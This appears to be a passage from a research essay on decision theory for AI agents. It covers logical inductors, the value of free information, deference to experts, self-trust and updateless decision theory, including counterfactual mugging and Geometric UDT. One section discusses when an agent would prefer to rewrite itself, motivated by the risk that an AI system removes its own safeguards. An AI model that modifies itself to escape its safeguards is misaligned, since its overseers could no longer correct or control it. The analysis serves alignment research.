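An inductor can predict its own action perfectly by predicting that it will take the $5 bill and then taking it, or by doing the same with the $10 bill. Both predictions are equally accurate, so the order of the traders can determine which bill it takes.

This is why the 2026 research sequence can read Garrabrant's agent as preferring the $5 bill. Anyone who wanted an agent that takes the $10 bill could put the traders in a different order. A reviewer raised the concern that this reading recognises only revealed preferences. The sequence accepts this, and adds that if taking the $5 bill caused prediction errors inside the agent, some wealthy trader would push for the $10 bill and might eventually succeed.

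In Garrabrant's example, however, no such errors occur, because every bet about the $10 bill is void. The market falsely estimates that the bill would bring almost nothing. A few forced trials would distinguish such a false belief from a preference. An agent that really preferred $5 would go back to it after seeing what the $10 bill brings. Garrabrant's agent switches to the $10 bill once exploration makes it try that bill, so the order of its traders had kept a false belief in place.

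## When following another computation pays

An auction identifies which hypotheses deserve influence by letting some of them make harmful mistakes. But an agent often has to decide in advance whether to let a computation influence it, using only its beliefs about that computation. Whether the influence benefits the agent depends on how it uses the result. It may look at the result and draw its own conclusions, or it may let the computation make the decision, without looking at the result first.

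### Free information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A gambler is considering a bet on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many more. If probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, as some philosophers held, both figures are correct. I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note proving that a maximiser of expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

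One of Hosiasson's examples is a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can work only in fine weather. Suppose the trip gains him 100 if the weather is fine and loses him 60 if it rains, and staying at home is worth 0. He gives fine weather a probability of 1/2, so he expects 20 from going. A free forecast is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. If it says "fine", the trip is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. If it says "rain", the trip is worth −28 and he stays at home. The two forecasts are equally likely, so before he reads the forecast he expects

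0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 0 = 34.

The 20 he expected without the forecast is the average of 68 and −28. If he doesn't look, he has to choose one action for both forecasts, and if he looks, he can choose the better action for each. The general proof has the same form. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k times the expected utility of action j given that result. Then

Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>j</sub> g(k, j) ≥ max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> g(k, j).

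The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. For each result, the best action does at least as well as any action fixed in advance, so the left side is at least as large as the right. The two sides are equal only if a single action is best after every result. If the forecast were right 60% of the time, the trip would be worth 36 after "fine" and 4 after "rain". The photographer would go either way, so the forecast would be worth nothing to him.

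Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states the assumptions behind the proof. The first is that looking doesn't alter the thing observed. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. A prisoner who expects his captor to scramble his reasoning can't be certain of this. Finally, the proof uses Savage's states, which the agent's choice can't affect. An agent that treats its own action as evidence might refuse a free look inside the closed box in Newcomb's problem, because it foresees that it would then take both boxes, which would be bad news about what the closed box contains.

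For an agent among other agents, the hardest of these conditions to meet is that nobody reacts to its having the information. In Dai's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player defects because it expects the second to simulate it, so the simulation changes the move it was meant to reveal.

Skyrms shows that the theorem covers running a computation as well as performing an experiment, even though the computation's result was fixed all along. This is because the theorem doesn't depend on what causes the agent's beliefs to change, which could be a vague impression or an hour's thought. The agent only has to regard the change as learning, meaning that if it supposes its later probability for some claim will be 0.8, its present probability for the claim, on that supposition, must be 0.8. However, thinking usually takes time or other resources, and an agent that has to act soon may not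 be able to wait for the result.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Skyrms's condition is a form of the reflection principle. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a version for a person's own later opinions in 1984, and Haim Gaifman gave a similar one for experts in 1988. Under the expert version, an agent should adopt whatever opinions the expert turns out to have. Someone who learns only that a trusted forecaster gives rain a probability of 70% should give it 70% too.

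*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that the reflection principle fails when experts are unsure whether they are the expert. Imagine a traveller who wants to rely on whichever of two guides, Ann and Ben, knows the region better, and who gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the better guide. Ann is 90% sure that she is. Under the reflection principle, if the traveller supposes that Ann is the better guide, he should adopt her opinions, including her 90% confidence that she is the better guide. But on that supposition, the probability is 1. So the traveller can't obey the principle, and the same problem arises with any expert who might have such doubts.

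Under a popular repair, the traveller adopts the opinions that the better guide would have after learning that she was the better guide. This removes the contradiction but is too permissive. Suppose each guide thinks the other has an 80% chance of being better. The traveller can still satisfy the repaired principle, because either guide would become certain on learning who is better. Yet if the traveller lets the better guide bet at even odds on who is better, that guide will bet on the other one and lose every time.

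Dorst and colleagues instead define deference in terms of decisions. An agent defers to a source if, for any decision, it prefers to use the source's probabilities rather than its own. The source chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to the source's probabilities and the agent's utilities. The agent *values* the source if, for every decision problem, it expects the source's choice to do at least as well as each fixed option, before learning the source's probabilities.

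The original guides pass this test despite their doubts. Suppose an offer gives the traveller 1 if Ann is the better guide and takes away x if Ben is. Ann gives herself a 90% chance of being better, so she would accept the offer on the traveller's behalf if 0.9 is more than 0.1x, or x is below 9. Ben gives Ann only a 20% chance, so he would accept it if x is below 0.25.

| Cost x | Better guide accepts | Average from handing over | Average from best fixed choice |
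|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Always | (1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)/2 |
| Between 0.25 and 9 | Only if it is Ann | 0.5 | (1 − x)/2 or 0, whichever is larger |
| Above 9 | Never | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the best fixed choice yields less than 0.38, so handing over the choice is better. In the other rows, handing it over makes no difference. The traveller can therefore gain from the better guide's judgement without knowing which guide is better, even if neither guide is certain. The gain depends on the better guide putting more probability on the truth than the traveller does.

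### Total trust

The test of valuing a source covers every possible decision, which makes it hard to check. Dorst and colleagues found a condition on opinions alone that amounts to the same thing. An agent *totally trusts* a source if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the source's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E stands for the agent's own expectation. On learning that the source has a high estimate, the agent must have a high estimate too, but it need not have the same one. Their main theorem states that an agent totally trusts a source if and only if it values that source. They prove this for models with finitely many possible worlds.

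One half of the proof shows that when an agent doesn't trust a source, following it leads to a bad decision in at least one case. Suppose that when the source estimates a painting's value at $60 or more, the agent expects it to be worth only $50. The agent must choose between the painting and a cash payment just under $60, close enough that none of the source's possible estimates lies between the two. If the agent follows the source, it takes the painting whenever the estimate is $60 or more and expects to lose almost $10 each time, so it would do better to always take the cash.

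The other half starts from a decision in which some fixed option beats following the source. Dorst and colleagues consider an agent's gain from always taking a particular option instead of following the source. They show that, for some option, the source's estimate of this gain is at least some positive number t only when the source chooses that option. In those cases, always taking the option and following the source have the same outcome, so the true gain is 0. An agent that knows this expects a gain of 0 where the source's estimate is at least t, so total trust fails.

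A weaker condition covers only single claims. It requires that if the source gives a claim a probability of at least t, so does the agent. This is not enough, even when the condition also covers probabilities conditional on other claims. In one counterexample, the agent gives three possible worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and meets the weaker condition. A bet pays 29 in the first world and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. In every world, the bet has a positive expected value under the source's probabilities, so the source accepts it. The agent expects to lose 0.26 on it.

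The theorem also links decisions to accuracy. An agent totally trusts a source exactly when it expects the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure, provided the measures cover estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of claims.

Most deference is limited to a subject. People rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether last weekend's bananas are still good to eat. The forum post *Local Trust* discusses Alice, an overconfident forecaster whom one should still allow to decide. For example, suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 10%, 75% or 90%, each on a third of days, and it rains on 5%, 70% and 95% of those days respectively. She is overconfident when she says 75%. Each day she can buy a ticket for 73 cents that pays $1 if it rains. She buys it on the two days out of three when she says 75% or 90%. It rains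 on 82.5% of those days, so she gains about 6 cents a day on average. Never buying would gain nothing, and always buying would lose about 16 cents a day.

Anyone who could see Alice's forecasts and knew her record would buy only when she said 90%, and would gain slightly more. This agrees with Good's theorem, since seeing a source's opinion and then deciding is never worse than letting the source decide. Deference is useful when an agent can't see the opinion in time or can't work out how to interpret it.

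### Trusting a later self

An agent that postpones a decision hands it to a later self, which will have computed more. A logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices in nearly the sense just described. Choose a later day for each day n by a rule such as "day 2n". The self-trust theorem then says roughly that

P<sub>now</sub>(claim | P<sub>later</sub>(claim) > p) ≥ p.

The inductor is at least 95% confident in a mathematical claim, conditional on its being more than 95% confident in that claim later. This holds in the limit, for any sequence of claims that an efficient program can write out.

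The rough version of the theorem fails for self-referential sentences such as "the later price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". Conditional on the later price being 50 cents or more, an inductor would give this sentence a probability near 0. The exact theorem therefore blurs the cut-off with a weight s, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the later price moves from p to slightly above it. It states that the expected value of s, counting s as 0 where the claim is false, is at least p times the expected value of s, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. With the blurred cut-off, the inductor's probability for the self-referential sentence stays near one half.

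A companion theorem extends this to estimates of quantities between 0 and 1, which brings it close to total trust. But both kinds of trust depend on what the truster expects, so they can be misplaced. The inductor that takes the $5 bill every day expects its later estimates to be sound, including the estimate that taking the $10 bill would yield almost nothing.

### Keeping one's own decision procedure

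*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) applies the idea of trust to actions. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. If an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves, its way of deciding will last. Demski and colleagues study this because a safe AI system might otherwise remove its own safeguards. Earlier work considered agents that must prove that their later actions will be good, and was limited by Löb's theorem, which restricts what a proof system can establish about its own reliability. *Understanding Trust* instead uses agents that reason with probabilities.

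These agents are updateless, meaning that they evaluate actions by the probabilities they held before making any observation. One version chooses its whole policy at once. If its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, since another policy always produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and is equally good. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance has no later decisions to trust. A realistic agent can't predict exactly what its later self will do, and must trust that self for more general reasons.

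Another version chooses a separate action for each observation, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other self presses red with probability r, it expects 10(1 − r) from green and 5r from red, so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. It then gets at most $5 when pressing green both times would have earned $10, so such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself.

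Demski and colleagues therefore assume that problems of this kind don't arise, and prove that the agent then has no strict preference for rewriting itself. Their most informative proof concerns an agent that can fix a single later response. Suppose that on Monday it could lock in what it will do on Wednesday. The argument has four steps:

1. Locking in an action is worth the same as pretending to lock it in and then taking that action on Wednesday anyway.
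2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of a Monday action, other than rewriting, and a Wednesday action.
3. The agent expects a Wednesday action chosen by maximising to be worth at least as much as the best Wednesday action it could name now.
4. The agent knows that its Wednesday self will choose by maximising, although it doesn't know what the choice will be.

So the agent can do at least as well by leaving Wednesday's decision alone. The coordination assumption is used between the third and fourth steps. It guarantees that the Wednesday self will choose its part of the best combination, even though it maximises only over its own action.

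The argument depends heavily on the third step. In Good's theorem, the benefit of deciding later follows from the laws of probability, but a bounded agent may not know how good the result of its own maximising will be. Demski and colleagues compare their assumption to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present their results as sketches, and concede that their limits on self-modification are severe and that the agent must be able to reason about its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction.

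They conjecture that a modified logical inductor could support a more realistic theorem, but its early prices can be almost arbitrary, which would make them a poor basis for updateless choice. Demski has since turned to trust between different learners. *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research mentoring programme MATS, gives his guiding question as when one boundedly rational learning process should come to trust another.

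### Better informed or more widely followed

A source can be worth trusting even if it has only one follower. The photographer's forecast is just as useful to him if nobody else reads it. A contract, however, is valuable because others follow it too, and it may contain no information about anything else. Two games show the difference.

Suppose P and Q each choose A or B, and both win if they choose the same one. R returns A or B according to a remote digit of pi that neither player has computed. If Q follows R with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks at random, P matches Q 95% of the time by following R, but only half the time by always choosing A or always choosing B. R meets Dorst and colleagues' test for a source in this decision. R contains no information about the world beyond what P already knows, but its result is good evidence about what Q will do.

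Suppose P and Q play the Prisoner's Dilemma, R returns "cooperate", and Q follows R. The test compares following R with each fixed option, while holding Q's behaviour at what P expects. Defecting always does better in this comparison, so R fails the test, however accurate it is about everything else. The case for following R has to rest on comparing both players following R with neither following it, which the test doesn't do.

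An agent's relation to its later self can be of either kind. If it will know more on Wednesday than it does on Monday, its Monday self has the same reason to defer to its Wednesday self as the photographer has to read the forecast. In the two-button example, the second self knows nothing useful that the first doesn't. The two selves need a contract, because pressing green is worthwhile only if the other self is likely enough to press green too.

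## Choosing without using what one has learned: updateless decisions

A contract between an agent's earlier and later selves is easy to keep while both know the same things, but once the later self learns something new, keeping it may no longer seem worthwhile. An updateless agent still follows the policy that was best according to its earlier probabilities. It can use what it has learned to select an action within that policy, but not to switch to a different policy.

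### A bet on a coin that has already landed

Nesov introduced the standard test case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of this arrangement before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

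Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. If you had known about the offer in advance, you could have agreed with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega. Nesov rules this out by having you hear of the offer too late, so only your way of reasoning can make you pay.

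One defender of paying asked readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads and that Omega had turned them away because they would have refused to pay after tails. They would then wish they were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when tails comes up. A critic answered that tails has already come up, so the two outcomes are no longer equally likely. Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which probabilities the choice should be based on.

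A symmetric version makes refusal look worse. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid after the other result. Always paying gains you $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while always refusing gains you nothing. But paying after one result doesn't affect whether you receive the $10,000 after that result.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. Alice therefore does better on average by hiding low cards, even though showing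 a low card once she has seen it would save her 25 cents.

The value of paying Omega also depends on what else the agent thought possible. A commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, being disposed to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and being disposed to refuse is worth p × $10,000. Refusing is better once p exceeds about 33%. An updateless agent that initially assigned No-mega a probability above that threshold would refuse even after meeting Omega.

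### Dai's updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai turned this way of choosing into a general procedure, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. It has a list of programs that might describe the world, with a probability for each program and a utility for each way they could run. For every possible Y, the agent works out how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

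The probabilities on the list never change. If some program doesn't depend on what S returns for X, it runs the same way for every Y and so doesn't affect the comparison. This is often enough to reproduce ordinary learning. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent scores points for accurately predicting the colour of each ball as it is drawn. The best policy is to state the proportion of remaining balls that are red. After one red ball the agent says 4/9, and after a second it says 3/8, as a Bayesian would.

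In counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. If S pays after tails, the agent ends up with nothing in that case and $10,100 after heads, or $5,050 on average. If S refuses, the agent keeps its $100 either way. Omega doesn't ask for money after heads, but the outcome there depends on its prediction of S, and so on what S would return after tails. The agent has to examine Omega's method to judge how closely the prediction follows S's output. If the prediction matches that output with probability q, whichever output S returns, paying is better on average once q exceeds 50.5%. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies such judgements but did not specify how it works.

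Dai's original version chooses one output for the one input it has received. A 2010 revision chooses the whole policy at once, which avoids coordination failures like the one between the two selves who press buttons. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent choosing a policy can always imitate one that conditions on everything it observes, but not the reverse. The best policy therefore can't do worse than conditioning does, measured by the starting probabilities.

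Choosing a policy is not enough, because an agent that updated on tails first would assign heads probability zero and still refuse to pay Omega. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes explicit that acting as one would have wanted to precommit requires both choosing a decision rule and not conditioning that choice on one's observations. Updatelessness makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, because neither player observes anything before choosing. Cooperation there depends on treating both moves as results of one computation, while paying Omega also depends on which probabilities the agent uses.

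In the notation reconstructed earlier, an updateless agent does not let its observation influence its choice of the rule f, so the rule has to cover every observation the agent might make. Demski and Garrabrant note that the theory therefore makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee all the situations it might face.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks you for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid when the digit was even. Someone who has not calculated the digit has the same reason to want to be a person who pays as in the coin version. Nesov intended the example to overturn the intuition that it matters that the digit could not have been odd, whereas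 the coin could have landed heads.

This complicates Omega's job because, if the digit is odd, Omega must predict what you would do if it were even. Nesov has Omega find the part of your program that checks the digit, replace its result, and run everything else unchanged. A commenter asked whether you would also pay if the question were whether 0 is even. Omega would then need to know what you would do if 0 were odd, which seems to have no objective answer because it depends on how Omega alters your program. Nesov replied that all your knowledge about a remote digit comes from one procedure, while your knowledge about 0 is spread through everything you do, so altering it would be harder but not different in kind. The problem disappears if Omega only has to predict what you would do if told that the digit is even, since it can run your program on that message.

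Dai suggested a reason to pay that doesn't require caring about impossible worlds. If Omega predicts by altering programs, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether it is the original or Omega's altered simulation. So it still doesn't know whether the digit is even, and paying may bring in the $10,000.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) puts the case for paying in terms of program design. An AI has to write a successor that will face Omega's offer about the millionth digit. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. The AI only has to decide whether the successor will pay, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that thinks both equally likely takes the bet. The successor must then pay even though the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.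 To treat its own later decisions the same way, the AI apparently has to keep its early probabilities for mathematical statements forever and accept losses for the sake of worlds it has proved impossible.

One participant in the discussion doubted that the analogy with a coin holds. In UDT, seeing a coin land tells the agent which of its possible worlds it is in, whereas a calculation can change which worlds the agent considers possible, and so change its evaluation of every policy. The participant had no theory for balancing the evaluations made before and after the calculation, and leaned towards not paying.

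### Letting an early stage choose

A bounded agent can't keep a prior over every mathematical statement, but it can choose a policy before it has finished thinking. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposes running a logical inductor for a short time, using its prices to estimate how well each of several policies would do, and adopting the policy with the highest estimate. Each policy is a program that reads the prices of the same inductor after a much longer run and returns an action. One policy might pay Omega whatever the later prices are, and another might pay only while the digit remains uncertain. If the short run doesn't determine the digit, the agent chooses the policy that always pays.

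An agent using this method also refuses to pay the researcher who sends messages about a possible scandal, whereas the auction-based agents learn to pay. The early stage evaluates the policy before any message arrives, so it can take into account the demands that refusing would prevent. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never exist. It chooses to plant if the early stage has to decide before that stage can infer that the agent exists.

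The result depends on how long the early stage runs. If it stops too soon, its prices are close to arbitrary. If it runs too long, it learns the digit and the agent refuses to pay. An agent that wants to pay even for digits that are easier to compute has to choose at a stage when it knows less, and so has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski offers no principle for choosing the stopping point and calls the method a dirty trick. A commenter suggested that a still earlier stage could decide how to use the early one, but someone would then have to fix the length of that stage.

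No stopping point helps in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses as an act of random exploration. Demski sketches an argument that such an agent will stop crossing:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. Once its prices reflect this, it will cross only when it explores.
2. If it crosses while exploring, the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one.
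3. The agent can follow this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if this claim has a proof, it is true" can also prove the claim.
4. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and stays off a bridge that it could have crossed safely on purpose.

Policy selection nevertheless partly answers the question of what would follow if a computation returned a different result. Someone outside a decision problem can imagine putting different agents into it. An agent inside the problem can approximate this outside view by going back to a stage of its reasoning when its choice was still open. Demski observes that each stage gives a different picture of what the choice would lead to, and that none is uniquely correct.

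### Whose decision to follow

In Nesov's alternative account of forgetting, an agent that forgets something becomes a different, more ignorant agent. It could instead remain itself, consult that ignorant agent, and carry out that agent's policy. On this view, an agent chooses "whose decision to follow" rather than making the updateless decision itself. As with any contract, it makes this choice on grounds other than what the decision will be.

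The ignorant agent is then an adjudicator in the sense introduced earlier. Its followers are the versions of the original agent that see heads and those that see tails, and its policy coordinates them because they all listen to it. A moral principle could play the same role, and so could the common knowledge of two different people, as long as it takes the form of an agent. This extends UDT, in which possible versions of one agent coordinate, to agents that were separate from the start.

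Nesov thinks that UDT as usually stated makes the agent forget too much. An agent that knows almost nothing can't calculate the best response to everything it might observe, or even write that response down. It may also lose the concepts in which it expresses its preferences. UDT may also make the agent retain too much, since it always keeps the original agent's preferences. An adjudicator could pursue a different version of them, provided the original agent would still think it worth following.

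Nesov is also dissatisfied with theories that arrange the past stages of a logical inductor in a fixed sequence, since these offer no obvious way to coordinate agents whose preferences and priors differ. Nesov would like an early computation to take account of its influence on anything that chooses to use its output, including computations that nobody listed as later stages. Nobody has worked this idea out in detail. It replaces the question of how long the early stage should run with the question of which ignorant agent to trust, and the second question is no easier than the first when several such agents recommend different policies.

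### When should an action depend on information?

Martín Soto, who worked on these problems with Demski, argues that no rule could answer such questions for every agent regardless of its beliefs. Learning a digit of pi may help an agent in many situations it can't foresee. But once its actions depend on the digit, its versions in the "even" and "odd" cases may work against each other, and it loses the expected $4,950. The same conflict arises for every fact an agent might learn, including facts about what other agents will do. An agent that always adapts to others gives them power over its actions, while one that never adapts may act on a mistake forever. (Both dangers are greatest when agents race to commit themselves first.)

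If an agent knew exactly when each fact would be useful, it could have both benefits. It could commit to calculating the digit if a quiz host asked for it, and to ignoring the digit if Omega appeared. Real agents can't list their future situations so precisely. Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on what the agent has learned, the information has already influenced the agent's policy. If it doesn't, the agent is deciding by its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

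Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of functional decision theory, commented that Soto had made updatelessness sound like a refusal to learn or a fear of information. Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent can learn anything, because learning just means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. He held that such an agent should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent specifically punishes it for knowing something, and that the punisher should lose by doing so. This fits Good's theorem, which also assumes that nobody reacts to the agent's having the information.

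Soto agreed that an updateless agent may choose in advance to let its actions depend on later information, and said the argument already allowed for this. The agent still has to decide in advance which information to use, and it can get this wrong. Another commenter proposed a simple rule that agents should update on the results of computations but not on observations. The commenter said this would never discourage clear thinking, and was willing to lose the occasional bet on a digit of pi for that benefit. Soto doubted that every agent would adopt this rule, or would give up the chance to exploit agents who did.

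Nesov questioned whether updating and not updating are alternatives, citing Gary Drescher's example, Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out whether the closed box is full. Once it knows, taking both boxes seems best, since that always adds $1,000. The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but it can easily foresee this argument, so it leaves the closed box empty. The dilemma played in turn, in which the second player could simulate the first, went wrong for the same reason.

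The agent has four policies for responding to its simulation:

| Policy | Predictions that would prove correct | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box in any case | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes in any case | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Take one if the closed box is full, both if it is empty | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both if the closed box is full, one if it is empty | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

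The last policy makes any prediction false, so a predictor can't rely on it. The first is profitable and easy to predict. Demski's early stage chooses this policy if the predictor has enough computing power to follow that stage.

In Nesov's reading, the predictor is the contract, and the agent must not use its knowledge of what the predictor does when deciding how to respond. The agent may already have that knowledge, and can use it immediately after choosing a policy, when it applies that policy. A large agent has reason to make some choices by small, simple reasoning, because smaller agents can then work out the result and respond to it. Nesov adds that an agent that updates on everything no longer consults the shared policy, so its actions don't depend on it. This is a different problem from the dependence being hard for others to see.

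This shows how an agent can know a fact and still get the benefits of not having used it. But Soto's argument is about which facts to treat this way. In Drescher's example the answer is clear, because the agent knows what the predictor can compute and what it rewards. When two agents know little about each other, each has to guess from its prior which of its choices the other can follow. An agent can use staging to keep a fact from influencing its choices, but whether it does so still depends on its prior.

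### Revising the prior

An agent that never changes its prior cannot correct a bad one. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers possibilities that an agent had not thought of when it chose its policy. In the paper's main example, Alice plays Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either dares or swerves. She gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if both dare. The other driver can predict her policy and moves first. Alice adopts the policy of daring whatever happens, because a sensible driver who predicts this will swerve. She then sees the other driver dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers might be reckless and dare whatever her policy is.

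An agent that updates in the usual way would swerve, since −1 is better than −10. A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore the new possibility and crash. An open-minded one asks what probability c it should have given to reckless drivers at the start, and follows the policy that would then have been best. Always daring would have been worth −10c, and swerving in reply to a dare would have been worth −1, so Alice swerves if c is above 1/10. If she decides that c should have been 1/20, she dares and crashes, because by her revised prior always daring was worth −0.5, which is better than −1. Her revised prior includes reckless drivers, but she does not raise their probability after seeing this one dare.

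An open-minded agent gives up some protection against exploitation. If Alice would settle on c = 1/2, a sensible predictor can deliberately dare to make her think of reckless drivers and swerve. She could refuse to reconsider whenever reconsidering would let others exploit her, but then she would crash into drivers who really are reckless. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both always avoid such exploitation and always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer following the best policy, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

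Demski goes further in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) by letting ordinary evidence eventually change the prior. The test case is a counterfactual mugging that repeats forever. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 and explains that it is still using the original coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead. The calculation is the same each time, so UDT always pays. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen.

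In Demski's view, the example shows that the usual arguments for UDT depend on the assumption that the agent's prior matches the problem. A real agent has to learn which problem it faces, so its prior must be broad, and a broad prior includes strange possibilities. Suppose the agent initially gave a 50% chance to being in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone who would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. It will then refuse them on Earth, even after it has seen that the lizards, like No-mega, do not exist.

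Demski's remedy is a condition called Eventual Learning. At any time, the agent acts as UDT would with a prior that already includes its earlier observations, and this prior includes more observations over time. For example, an agent might leave out of the prior only what it had learned in the last 50 weeks. If Omega asked every week for payment on the same toss, the agent would pay 50 times and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because each toss would be too recent to be in the prior. The condition does not specify how long the delay should be, so an agent with no delay would satisfy it but never pay.

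This agent is inconsistent over time. Before the toss, it would prefer to pay every week, so it would rewrite itself to do so if it could. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection, and replies that a reason that looks good to the prior is not always a good reason. Suppose people built an AI to use UDT with human probabilities, and had narrowed those probabilities down to two candidates, one of them disastrous. They would want the AI to find out which candidate was right and then use it, rather than hedge between the two forever. Demski argues that people are in the same position with their own priors.

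This proposal is broader than the 2023 one. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a co-author of the 2023 proposal explained that they had meant the agent to revise its prior only when it became aware of new possibilities or thought further about how to set priors. Learning that a coin landed tails is neither of these, so under the 2023 proposal the agent may keep paying.

### A bargain between hypotheses

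In *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), Demski replaces the delay with a bargain. The designers of a superintelligent AI don't know whether human values favour rainbows or puppies, and give each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. The AI can find out within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Any other outcome is worth 0. Finding out and then making whichever people value is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so an updateless AI chooses to learn.

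The result changes if each hypothesis also attaches value to what the AI would have made had the other hypothesis been true. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows, and so 100 on average. Finding out what people value is still worth only 95, so the updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI updates and makes the right thing, which guarantees 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Among the policies that leave neither worse off, the AI chooses the one that maximises

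(value under "rainbows" − 100) × (value under "puppies" − 90).

This rule is the Nash bargaining solution. With the numbers above, any gain under one hypothesis is a loss under the other, so the AI acts on what it learns. Bargaining matters more if rainbows are easier to make in one world than in the other. In a variation with invented numbers, filling the puppy world with rainbows is worth 300 under the rainbow hypothesis, and the AI can divide each world between rainbows and puppies.

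| Policy | Value under "rainbows" | Value under "puppies" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT: rainbows in both worlds | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Updating: the right thing in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Geometric UDT | 200 | 120 | 160 |

Under the bargain, the rainbow world contains only puppies, and the puppy world is two thirds rainbows and one third puppies. An agent could reach the same policy by maximising expected utility with a prior of 3/13 for the rainbow hypothesis. Demski calls this kind of prior fair, and distinguishes it from the honest prior, which expresses what the designers believe and is 1/2 here. Under the honest prior, the bargain has an expected utility of 160, compared with 200 for UDT, but it guarantees that people who value puppies get at least what an updating AI would have given them.

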